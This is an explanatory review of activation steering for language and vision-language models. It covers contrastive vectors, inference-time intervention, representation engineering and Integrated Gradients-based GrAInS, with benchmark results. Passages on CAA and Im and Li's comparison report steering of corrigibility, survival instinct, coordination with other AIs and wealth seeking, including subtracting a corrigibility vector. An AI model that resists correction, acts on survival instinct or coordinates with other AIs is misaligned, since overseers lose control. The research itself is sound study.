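# Steering language and vision-language models through their activations instead of fine-tuning them

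## What steering changes in a model and what fine-tuning changes

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. The model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. Steering adds another list of numbers partway through, which might make polite answers more likely or false ones less likely. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Fine-tuning, the older and more common method, changes the weights through further training. Researchers also steer vision-language models, which take an image along with text.

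Researchers disagree on how to find the steering vector, the list of numbers added to a model's activations. Some think one direction per behaviour is enough. Others first look for the words or image regions that most influenced the output, or train the vector on pairs of better and worse answers. Some think a good prompt or a little fine-tuning still works better than steering.

### One prompt through a transformer

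Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "I hate you because", a transformer first splits the text into tokens. Tokens are often whole words, so this prompt probably has four. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba used in many steering experiments, each list has 3,584 numbers, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

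The four lists then go through the layers, 28 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers at "because" come to depend on "hate". The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the list that was already there, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. For one token:

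h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The list h is the token's activation at that layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Steering depends on this persistence. A vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 28 if nothing in between has cancelled it.

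Attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token. The model multiplies the final activation at "because" by another table to get a score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

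A whole response has a probability too, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people take logarithms and add:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response y. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second 0.2, the two together have probability 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

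Much of the work on steering uses the difference between two log-probabilities. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which picks out influential tokens before building a steering vector, subtracts the log-probability of a dispreferred response from that of a preferred one. A difference of 3 makes the preferred response about 20 times as probable as the other, but both may still be so improbable that the model never produces either.

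### How an image gets in

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, describe how LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model, processes an image. The system crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. An image encoder called CLIP turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a small adapter network converts that list into a visual token, which is the same length as a word embedding. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the adapter was a single matrix. The visual tokens go in front of the text tokens, and the language model processes the whole sequence as one prompt.

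Visual tokens have the same number of dimensions as word embeddings but do not correspond to words. Neo and colleagues note that decoding them into vocabulary words as they enter the language model gives nothing meaningful.

A visual token can represent several image patches. Qwen2.5-VL uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each group of four neighbours into one token, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches but 256 visual tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, Google's open model, averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, or sixteen patches per token. When a prompt contains an image and a short question, most of its tokens are still visual, so a method that steers "every token" mostly steers the image.

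### Fine-tuning, LoRA and DPO

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Developers measure the model's error with a formula called a loss, compute how each weight affects the loss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory for a large model and produces a complete new copy of the model to store.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper version. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

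W' = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the inner dimension, or rank, is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

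Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, concerns what the training aims at. Its data are preference pairs, meaning a better and a worse response to the same input. The earlier approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then trained the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both stages with one loss:

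loss = −log σ( β · [ (log π(y₊|x) − log π₀(y₊|x)) − (log π(y₋|x) − log π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

In this formula, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the dispreferred one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more log-probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the dispreferred one does. The frozen copy also keeps the model near its starting point, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and β sets how strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between these two gains, so it can fall even while both responses become less probable.

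LoRA limits which parameters training can change, while DPO sets the training objective, so they are easy to combine. Many developers train LoRA matrices with DPO. A DPO-style loss can also be used to train a steering vector.

### The steering step

Steering leaves W alone and changes h:

h' = h + λv

The steering vector v has as many numbers as the activation, and steering multiplies v by the strength λ and adds the result to the activation. Researchers usually find v by comparing activations on texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model processed "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued with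 "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This is a single showcase example, but it illustrates the kind of change researchers want.

Steering requires choosing the layer at which to add the vector. Turner and colleagues say that the middle layers work best, in line with earlier work, but their own test of a wedding vector fits this only loosely. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the vector had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6. There, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the choice by adding a separate vector at every layer.

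Steering methods also differ in which token positions they change. Turner and colleagues add their vector at only some positions in the prompt. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of steering as an addition to all tokens at a layer, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise steer every position, including each token the model generates. Adding a global vector, which is the same for every prompt and token, amounts to changing a bias term in the network.

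Researchers usually choose the strength, λ, by trying several values on held-out examples. Turner and colleagues typically use values below 15. On a test of truthfulness, Nguyen and colleagues found the best λ to be 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 for Qwen2.5-7B. Values from different papers are hard to compare because the length of v varies. Each layer also normalises its input, so the effect of λ depends on how long λv is relative to h. Nguyen and colleagues also use norm rescaling, which returns the steered activation to its original length.

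Steering vectors take very little storage. One vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B adds up to about 100,000 numbers. Setting the steering strength λ to zero restores the original model exactly.

### Why people want an alternative to fine-tuning

The usual reasons for steering a model instead of fine-tuning it are data, compute, forgetting and reversibility. Nguyen and colleagues build their vectors from 50 examples. They report 96 seconds on a single GPU for a text model and about five minutes for a vision-language model, compared with 30 to 3,600 minutes for LoRA. That range is so wide that the saving must depend heavily on the set-up. They and Weng and colleagues also cite catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages abilities the model already had. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Weights to Activations* that an operator can switch steering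 on, adjust it or remove it at once, which suits temporary or context-dependent changes.

These arguments are strongest against full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so a developer can remove the additions, and Ostermann and colleagues themselves describe methods of this family as modular and non-persistent. Prompting needs no training, and a developer can undo it by deleting the added text. Some steering methods also need a lot of data. Weng and colleagues criticize AlphaSteer, a method that learns when to intervene, for needing 12,000 general queries for its training.

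Few studies directly compare steering with fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their experiments because they wanted to study lighter interventions. Ostermann and colleagues also found few comparisons, and call their own ratings of the methods indicative rather than definitive. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which commercial services do not normally give to outsiders, so most of the published evidence comes from open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters.

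### The tests that recur

The same ten tests recur in this literature. Some scoring methods use text the model generates, while others only compare the probabilities it assigns to prewritten answers.

| Test | What it measures | What the scorer looks at |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model avoids common myths and falsehoods | Usually the probabilities of listed answers; in some versions, generated text |
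| ToxiGen | Toxicity, using machine-written statements about minority groups, many hateful only by implication | In steering papers, often a multiple-choice answer |
| FaithEval | Whether answers stick to a supplied passage, even a misleading or contradictory one | A multiple-choice or short answer |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning across 57 subjects | Usually the probabilities of the answer options |
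| MMMU | College-level questions that involve images | Usually the option named in generated text |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | The final number in a generated solution |
| MMHal-Bench | Hallucination in answers about images | Generated text, which another model judges |
| POPE | Whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the image | A generated yes or no |
| SPA-VL | Safety of responses to images and questions | In steering papers, mainly the probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred response |
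| AxBench | Whether steering brings a chosen concept into the output | Generated text, which a model rates for the concept, the instruction and fluency |

MMLU, MMMU and GSM8K serve mostly to check whether steering has damaged general abilities it was not meant to change.

Papers can score the same test in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues report multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and FaithEval, but do not state whether they choose the answer by its probability or read it from generated text. For TruthfulQA, they also report BLEU accuracy, which counts a model's written answer as correct if its wording overlaps more with a true reference than with a false one (BLEU is a standard measure of overlap). Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gets 34.15% on multiple-choice accuracy and 38.19% on BLEU accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B gets 51.41% and 47.65%.

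GPT-4o judges the MMHal-Bench responses, and its verdicts correlated at 0.82 with those of nine human annotators. The main SPA-VL score is the share of cases in which the preferred response has the higher log-probability, so it involves no generated text. Every extra token lowers a summed log-probability, so comparing sums tends to favour the shorter response unless the scorer corrects for length. A steering vector can also raise the score without changing the text the model would generate.

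## One direction for each behaviour

The simplest view of steering is that one global vector is enough to control a behaviour. Its supporters look for a single direction that separates, for example, truthful from untruthful text, and add the same vector to the model's activations for every prompt. Finding the vector takes only forward passes, the ordinary runs a model makes to produce text, without the gradient calculations that training requires. An operator can also vary the vector's strength continuously, which isn't possible with a word in a prompt.

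Turner and colleagues speculate that steering could bring out abilities that no prompt would. They imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and of mathematicians who write awkwardly. The model would assign a low probability to eloquent mathematical prose whatever the prompt, but steering might activate its eloquence and its mathematical ability at once. The rest of the case for steering depends on how models represent concepts.

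### Why one direction might be enough

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. An activation of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, moving the point in one direction makes the text politer, and moving it in another makes it more formal. Researchers measure how far a point already lies along a direction by taking the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Turner and colleagues also assume that the direction for something like love versus hate stays about the same across a broad class of inputs, since otherwise one vector could not work for every prompt.

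Some of the evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering is stronger evidence, because if adding "Love" minus "Hate" produces more loving text, the direction must affect what the model generates, at least in the limited contexts that Turner and colleagues examined.

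Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found other signs that such directions are general. They compared a refusal vector with the activation at each token of a response. Activations at phrases such as "I cannot help" pointed the same way as the vector, while those at phrases describing the harmful request pointed the other way. A vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B also worked at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, though its effect dropped sharply around layer 17. Vectors from the base model, which had not been trained for chat, also steered the chat version.

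### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Five methods from 2023 made this view popular. Their original experiments are dated because they used models such as OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current ones, but later work still builds on the methods.

Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only a single contrast pair of prompts. They run the model on both prompts, padding the shorter one to match the longer, and record the activations at every position as they enter the chosen layer. They then multiply the difference by λ and add it to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token. The steering vector is therefore a short series of vectors, one for each position in the padded prompts, and it affects later tokens only through attention.

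In one test, OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, continued 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to draw out toxic text. Steering lowered the average toxicity, as rated by an automatic scorer, from 0.134 to 0.112. For LLaMA-3-8B the change was smaller, from 0.114 to 0.108. The effect on sentiment was larger. Steering raised LLaMA-3-8B's success rate at continuing a negative film review in a positive tone from 42% to 67%, and its success rate in the opposite direction from 14% to 27%.

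A single pair of prompts is easy to write but gives a noisy direction. "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and subtracting their activations keeps all the differences. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs to get their showcase examples, and list some that failed.

Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, reduces the noise by averaging. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answering yes counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. They append "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, and read the activation at that letter:

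v = average of [ h(question + answer with the behaviour) − h(question + opposite answer) ]

The letter is the last token, so its activations can reflect the whole question. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied CAA to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters and used the last token's activations for this reason. The two copies differ only in the letter, so the subtraction removes the content of the question. Panickssery and colleagues used from 290 pairs for corrigibility to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

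"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For hallucination, the corresponding values were 0.54, 0.78 and 0.42. Adding the sycophancy vector, however, slightly lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

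Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form responses from the 7B model from 0 to 10, because choosing a letter is much easier than writing an answer. Adding the vector raised corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 and preference for immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38, but refusal stayed at 4.62. The multiple-choice results carried over to written text for some behaviours but not others. The researchers also report that MMLU scores changed little.

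### Steering only some attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make models more truthful while changing as little as possible. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the activation. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads in total. Li and colleagues joined TruthfulQA questions to true or false answers, giving 5,918 examples, and recorded every head's output at the last token. They trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was 83.3% accurate.

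"Inference-Time Intervention" reports a 40% gap between how accurately probes identify true answers and how often the model generates them. The paper presents this gap as a sign that the model represents more information about what is true than its answers show. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a probe would reach 50% accuracy by random guessing.

The method ranks the heads by probe accuracy and steers only the best, 48 of them in the main experiments:

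head output' = head output + λσv

Here v is the direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along v, so λ is measured in standard deviations. The method adds the scaled direction at each step as the model generates its answer. The paper puts the minimum number of examples at about 40, and Li and colleagues chose their settings using 81 questions.

The probe's own weights also define a direction, and Li and colleagues compared them with the difference of means. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe weights and 42.3% with the difference of means. Evidently, the direction that best separates two groups is not the best one for moving a model from one group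 to the other. Steering all the heads gave only 35.4%.

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The directions came from other questions in the same benchmark, but they also had some effect on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. There, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at picking the true answer over a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3%.

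Li and colleagues also trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace with several dimensions rather than a single direction.

### Taking the first principal component

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, instead find the direction with principal component analysis. For a concept such as truthfulness, they put each example into a template that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and record the activations at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they instruct the model to be honest in one run and dishonest in another, and record the activations at every token of the response. They subtract the activations within each pair and take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128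 pairs are usually enough. To steer the model, they add this direction to a layer's activations at every token.

The first principal component can differ a lot from the difference of means. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking politeness and the second tracking length, and three contrast pairs gave these values:

| Pair | Polite text | Rude text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
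| 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, −3) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is (2, 0), which represents only politeness. The polite text is longer in the first pair and shorter by the same amount in the second, so length cancels out. The first principal component is different. Subtracting the average from each difference leaves (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0). All the remaining variation is in length, so the component is (0, 1). Adding it would make the text longer but not more polite.

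Averaging the differences and taking their first principal component give similar directions when the pairs vary mainly in how strongly they show the behaviour. For example, differences of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (6, 0) have an average of (3, 0) and a first principal component of (1, 0), which point the same way.

Even then, the component's sign is arbitrary. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same line, so the software may return either, and adding (−1, 0) would make the model ruder. Somebody has to check which end the polite examples are on. Zou and colleagues otherwise avoid labels, but use them to set the sign. The difference of means doesn't need this check, because it always points from the examples without the behaviour to the examples with it.

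Another difficulty arises when the differences are all nearly the same, because the principal component depends on variation among them, and a perfectly consistent behaviour would leave none. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the order of subtraction in every other pair, so that the differences alternate between v and −v and vary along the desired direction.

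Zou and colleagues tested steering on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. A fixed vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 31.0% to 34.1%, and that of the 13B version from 35.9% to 42.4%. The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points, to 54.0% for the 13B model, came from a different technique, which runs each input with two opposing prompts and uses the difference in activations as a new vector for that input. This takes more than three times as much computation. They acknowledge that a fixed vector pushes in the same direction regardless of the input and may therefore control the model less well. Their results are stronger evidence for the existence of a truthfulness direction than for steering with one fixed vector.

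In-context vectors (ICV), which Sheng Liu, Lei Xing and James Zou proposed in 2023, also use a principal component. The examples are task demonstrations like those people put in prompts, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. The number of demonstrations is flexible because they don't have to fit in the prompt. According to *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), the method feeds each input and its target to the model separately, joins the resulting activations and extracts a component from them. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) groups ICV with CAA because both reduce differences between positive and negative demonstrations to one vector.

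ICV takes activations from the last token of each text and steers every token at every layer. Adding vectors in so many places could make the activations far longer than those the model normally produces, so ICV also scales each one back to its original length (norm rescaling). For example, adding (5, 2) to the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (8, 6), which has length 10. Halving this gives (4, 3), which has the original length but a new direction.

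### A later comparison

These papers used different models, tests and places to add the vector, so their results don't show which way of finding a direction is best. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and changed only how they computed the vector.

They also proved that, of all fixed vectors, the difference of means brings negative activations closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. In the example above, that average is 10 without steering, 6 after adding the difference of means, (2, 0), and 11 after adding the principal component, (0, 1). The proof only covers distances between activations, though, and a smaller distance need not mean better behaviour.

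The next table gives Im and Li's results for three kinds of vector. The multiple-choice columns show accuracy in percent. The open-ended columns show the difference between GPT-4's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, with the vector added and with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: difference of means | Multiple choice: principal component | Multiple choice: classifier | Open-ended: difference of means | Open-ended: classifier |
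|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 64 | 48 | 50 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

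On multiple choice, the difference of means worked best for all seven behaviours. On open-ended answers it worked best for only four, and for corrigibility the classifier's effect was more than three times as large. The principal component had almost no effect on open-ended answers. Im and Li used λ = 1 and λ = −1 for all the vectors in the open-ended test, although the vectors have different lengths, so some of these differences may reflect strength rather than direction.

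The comparison also disadvantages the rival methods, partly because two of them differ from the published methods they are named after. Im and Li label the classifier vector "ITI", but Li and colleagues had rejected that vector, the probe weights, in favour of the difference of means. Im and Li's formula for representation engineering leaves out the alternating subtraction. CAA's question format may also worsen the principal component's results, because each difference includes the difference between "A" and "B", which changes sign depending on which letter matches the behaviour. An average over balanced pairs cancels this out, but a principal component could pick up the letter instead of the behaviour.

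Even so, the main finding agrees with the earlier papers. Li and colleagues got their best results from the difference of means, and it also did best overall when Zou and colleagues compared five kinds of direction for a concept of wellbeing. The difference of means is the safest default for anyone who wants a single vector.

Im and Li also found that, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 percentage points for one-boxing and 53 for survival instinct. The vector is the right size to move a negative example to where the positive ones are, so it pushes an example that is already there too far. This method still had the best overall score because it helped so much on the questions the unsteered model got wrong.

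### Why the same vector works on some inputs and not others

Two papers from 2026 help to explain this mixed record. After a vector is added, later layers transform it, and because those layers are not linear, its effect could in principle be completely different for every prompt. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured how each layer responds to small changes at many different activations and found the responses strongly correlated. A small change to the activations therefore has a similar effect on many inputs, which a global vector needs to work.

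They still vary the amount they add. They find the direction with a difference of means, use the dot product to measure how much of the feature an activation already has, and base the size of the push on how far the activation is from a target. An activation that has already reached the target gets no push, which should avoid the harm that Im and Li found.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed vector can fail even when the linear hypothesis is true. A space with 3,584 dimensions can have at most 3,584 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, so changing one concept also changes others.

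For any input, Gao and colleagues imagine a line from the current activation to one that would produce fluent text expressing the concept. A steering vector averaged over many examples will usually deviate a little from that line. The deviation helps if it consists mostly of the concept itself and hinders if it consists mostly of other concepts. Researchers can estimate the size of the deviation but not which concepts make it up, because different combinations can add up to the same vector. A deviation of (2, 0), for instance, could come from one concept or from the sum of two, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

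They conclude that we can predict a vector's average effect but not its effect on a particular input. In experiments with 100 concepts and several models, they found the geometry that their account predicts. If they are right, collecting more contrast pairs will improve the average but won't make one vector work on every prompt. Other researchers have indeed found uneven effects across prompts.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

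Supporters of global vectors concede that someone has to tune the layer and the strength. Turner and colleagues say this makes Activation Addition less user-friendly than prompting, although they found that good settings are fairly stable, so each use doesn't need a new search. The layer seems easier to choose. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that nearly all behaviours responded best around layer 13 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. But they used the same strength, λ, at every layer, and they note that different layers may need different strengths.

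The best strength depends on the behaviour and on what the user wants. Im and Li tried six values of the strength, λ, for each behaviour in their multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues have no theory for choosing the strength and recommend trial and error. When they raised it, their combined score for truthful and informative answers rose, then fell because the model increasingly declined to comment. They suggest a high strength for users who worry most about false answers and a lower one for users who also want helpful answers.

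Panickssery and colleagues kept λ small because larger values made the writing worse. They think the limit comes partly from adding the vector at every token after the prompt, and suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow a larger λ with the same loss of quality.

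## Choosing the influential tokens first: Integrated Gradients and GrAInS

Panickssery and colleagues suggested steering fewer, better-chosen tokens. GrAInS also chooses tokens, but earlier, to decide what goes into the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues released it in July 2025 and published it a year later at the ACL conference.

Nguyen and colleagues think that vectors built from contrast pairs are imprecise. A few words in a prompt often have the most influence in pushing a model towards a false or toxic answer, while many others hardly matter. Subtracting the activations for one text from those for another doesn't show which words matter most, and it ignores the model's output probabilities, whose gradients carry that information. They worry that a vector built this way will overcorrect and damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. Images make the problem worse, because a model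 may answer one question from a few patches of the picture and another mostly from the wording.

GrAInS therefore first scores each token in the prompt by how far it moved the model towards a better or a worse response, then builds the vector from the few tokens with the most extreme scores. These attribution scores come from Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method that researchers first tried on image classifiers and small text models.

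### Why a plain gradient can miss an important input

A gradient measures how much a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output is its coefficient multiplied by its value. The gradient is the nearest equivalent to these coefficients in a neural network, so multiplying the gradient by the input is a natural first attempt at attribution.

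Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it fails with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Consider the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. It rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

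This problem is called saturation. It may also occur in a language model that is already almost certain of its answer. Slightly changing the decisive word then makes no difference, although deleting it would change the answer.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input, which should contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance:

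IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃)) / ∂xⱼ dα

Here x is the real input, x̃ is the baseline and xⱼ is one of the numbers in the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x̃ + α(x − x̃) moves from the baseline to the real input.

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, equal to the rise in the output.

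Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a language model, so software takes the gradient at a few evenly spaced points and averages those. With five steps, the example looks like this:

| Step | α | Point on the path | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8, a fifth too low. With 25 steps it would be 0.96.

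Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so non-linear. GrAInS uses five steps for most models and ten for Gemma 3 12B. These are very few steps, but GrAInS only needs to rank the tokens, and a rough sum may do that correctly. With five steps, the last point is the real prompt, so a fifth of the weight goes to the plain gradient that Integrated Gradients was designed to improve on.

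### The axioms

Attribution methods are hard to test by experiment. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels makes the prediction collapse, the scores may be right, or the network may have failed because it wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method that has them all. The table compares Integrated Gradients with gradient times input.

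| Property | Requirement | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃) | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function ignores gets zero | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function give the same scores | Yes | Yes |
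| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their scores | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores | Yes | Yes |

The advantages of Integrated Gradients over plain gradients are completeness and the first kind of sensitivity, which follows from completeness. Nguyen and colleagues partly justify their choice of Integrated Gradients by mistakenly writing that plain gradients lack implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues state that plain gradients have this property and that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it.

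Developers can also use completeness as a check by adding up the scores and comparing the total with f(x) − f(x̃). If the two don't match, they can use more steps. In the example, five steps give a total of 0.8 instead of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a straight path from the baseline to the input, but they could have used a curved one. Any path gives an attribution method that satisfies every property in the table except symmetry, which only the straight path guarantees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs still rest on assumptions, since each proof covers only kinds of method chosen in advance. The paper nonetheless considers it a point in favour of Integrated Gradients that several different sets of axioms lead to the same formula.

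Reasonable methods can still assign credit differently. Suppose f is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the whole increase of 1 and gives the second number nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, changes the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

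### What counts as no information

All the scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images. For text, they use an all-zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any real word. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of zeros represents the least important word possible. Nguyen and colleagues allow either zeros or the embedding of a mask token.

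A poor baseline can hide an important input. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) points out that a black pixel gets no credit against a black baseline, even if it is part of the object, because the term xⱼ − x̃ⱼ is zero. The axioms hold for any baseline and path, so they don't help the user choose them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that if the function is flat along the entire path, every score is zero. Integrated Gradients therefore solves saturation only when the path crosses a region where the output changes.

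In a language model, the point halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "blind" is a vector that never occurred in training, so the model's response there may have little to do with how it normally processes the word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient score taken at the real prompt with one averaged along the path. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were unreliable and so large that they dominated the average, and the paper concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models. With five steps, GrAInS takes its first gradient at α = 0.2, which may reduce this distortion by skipping the points closest to the baseline.

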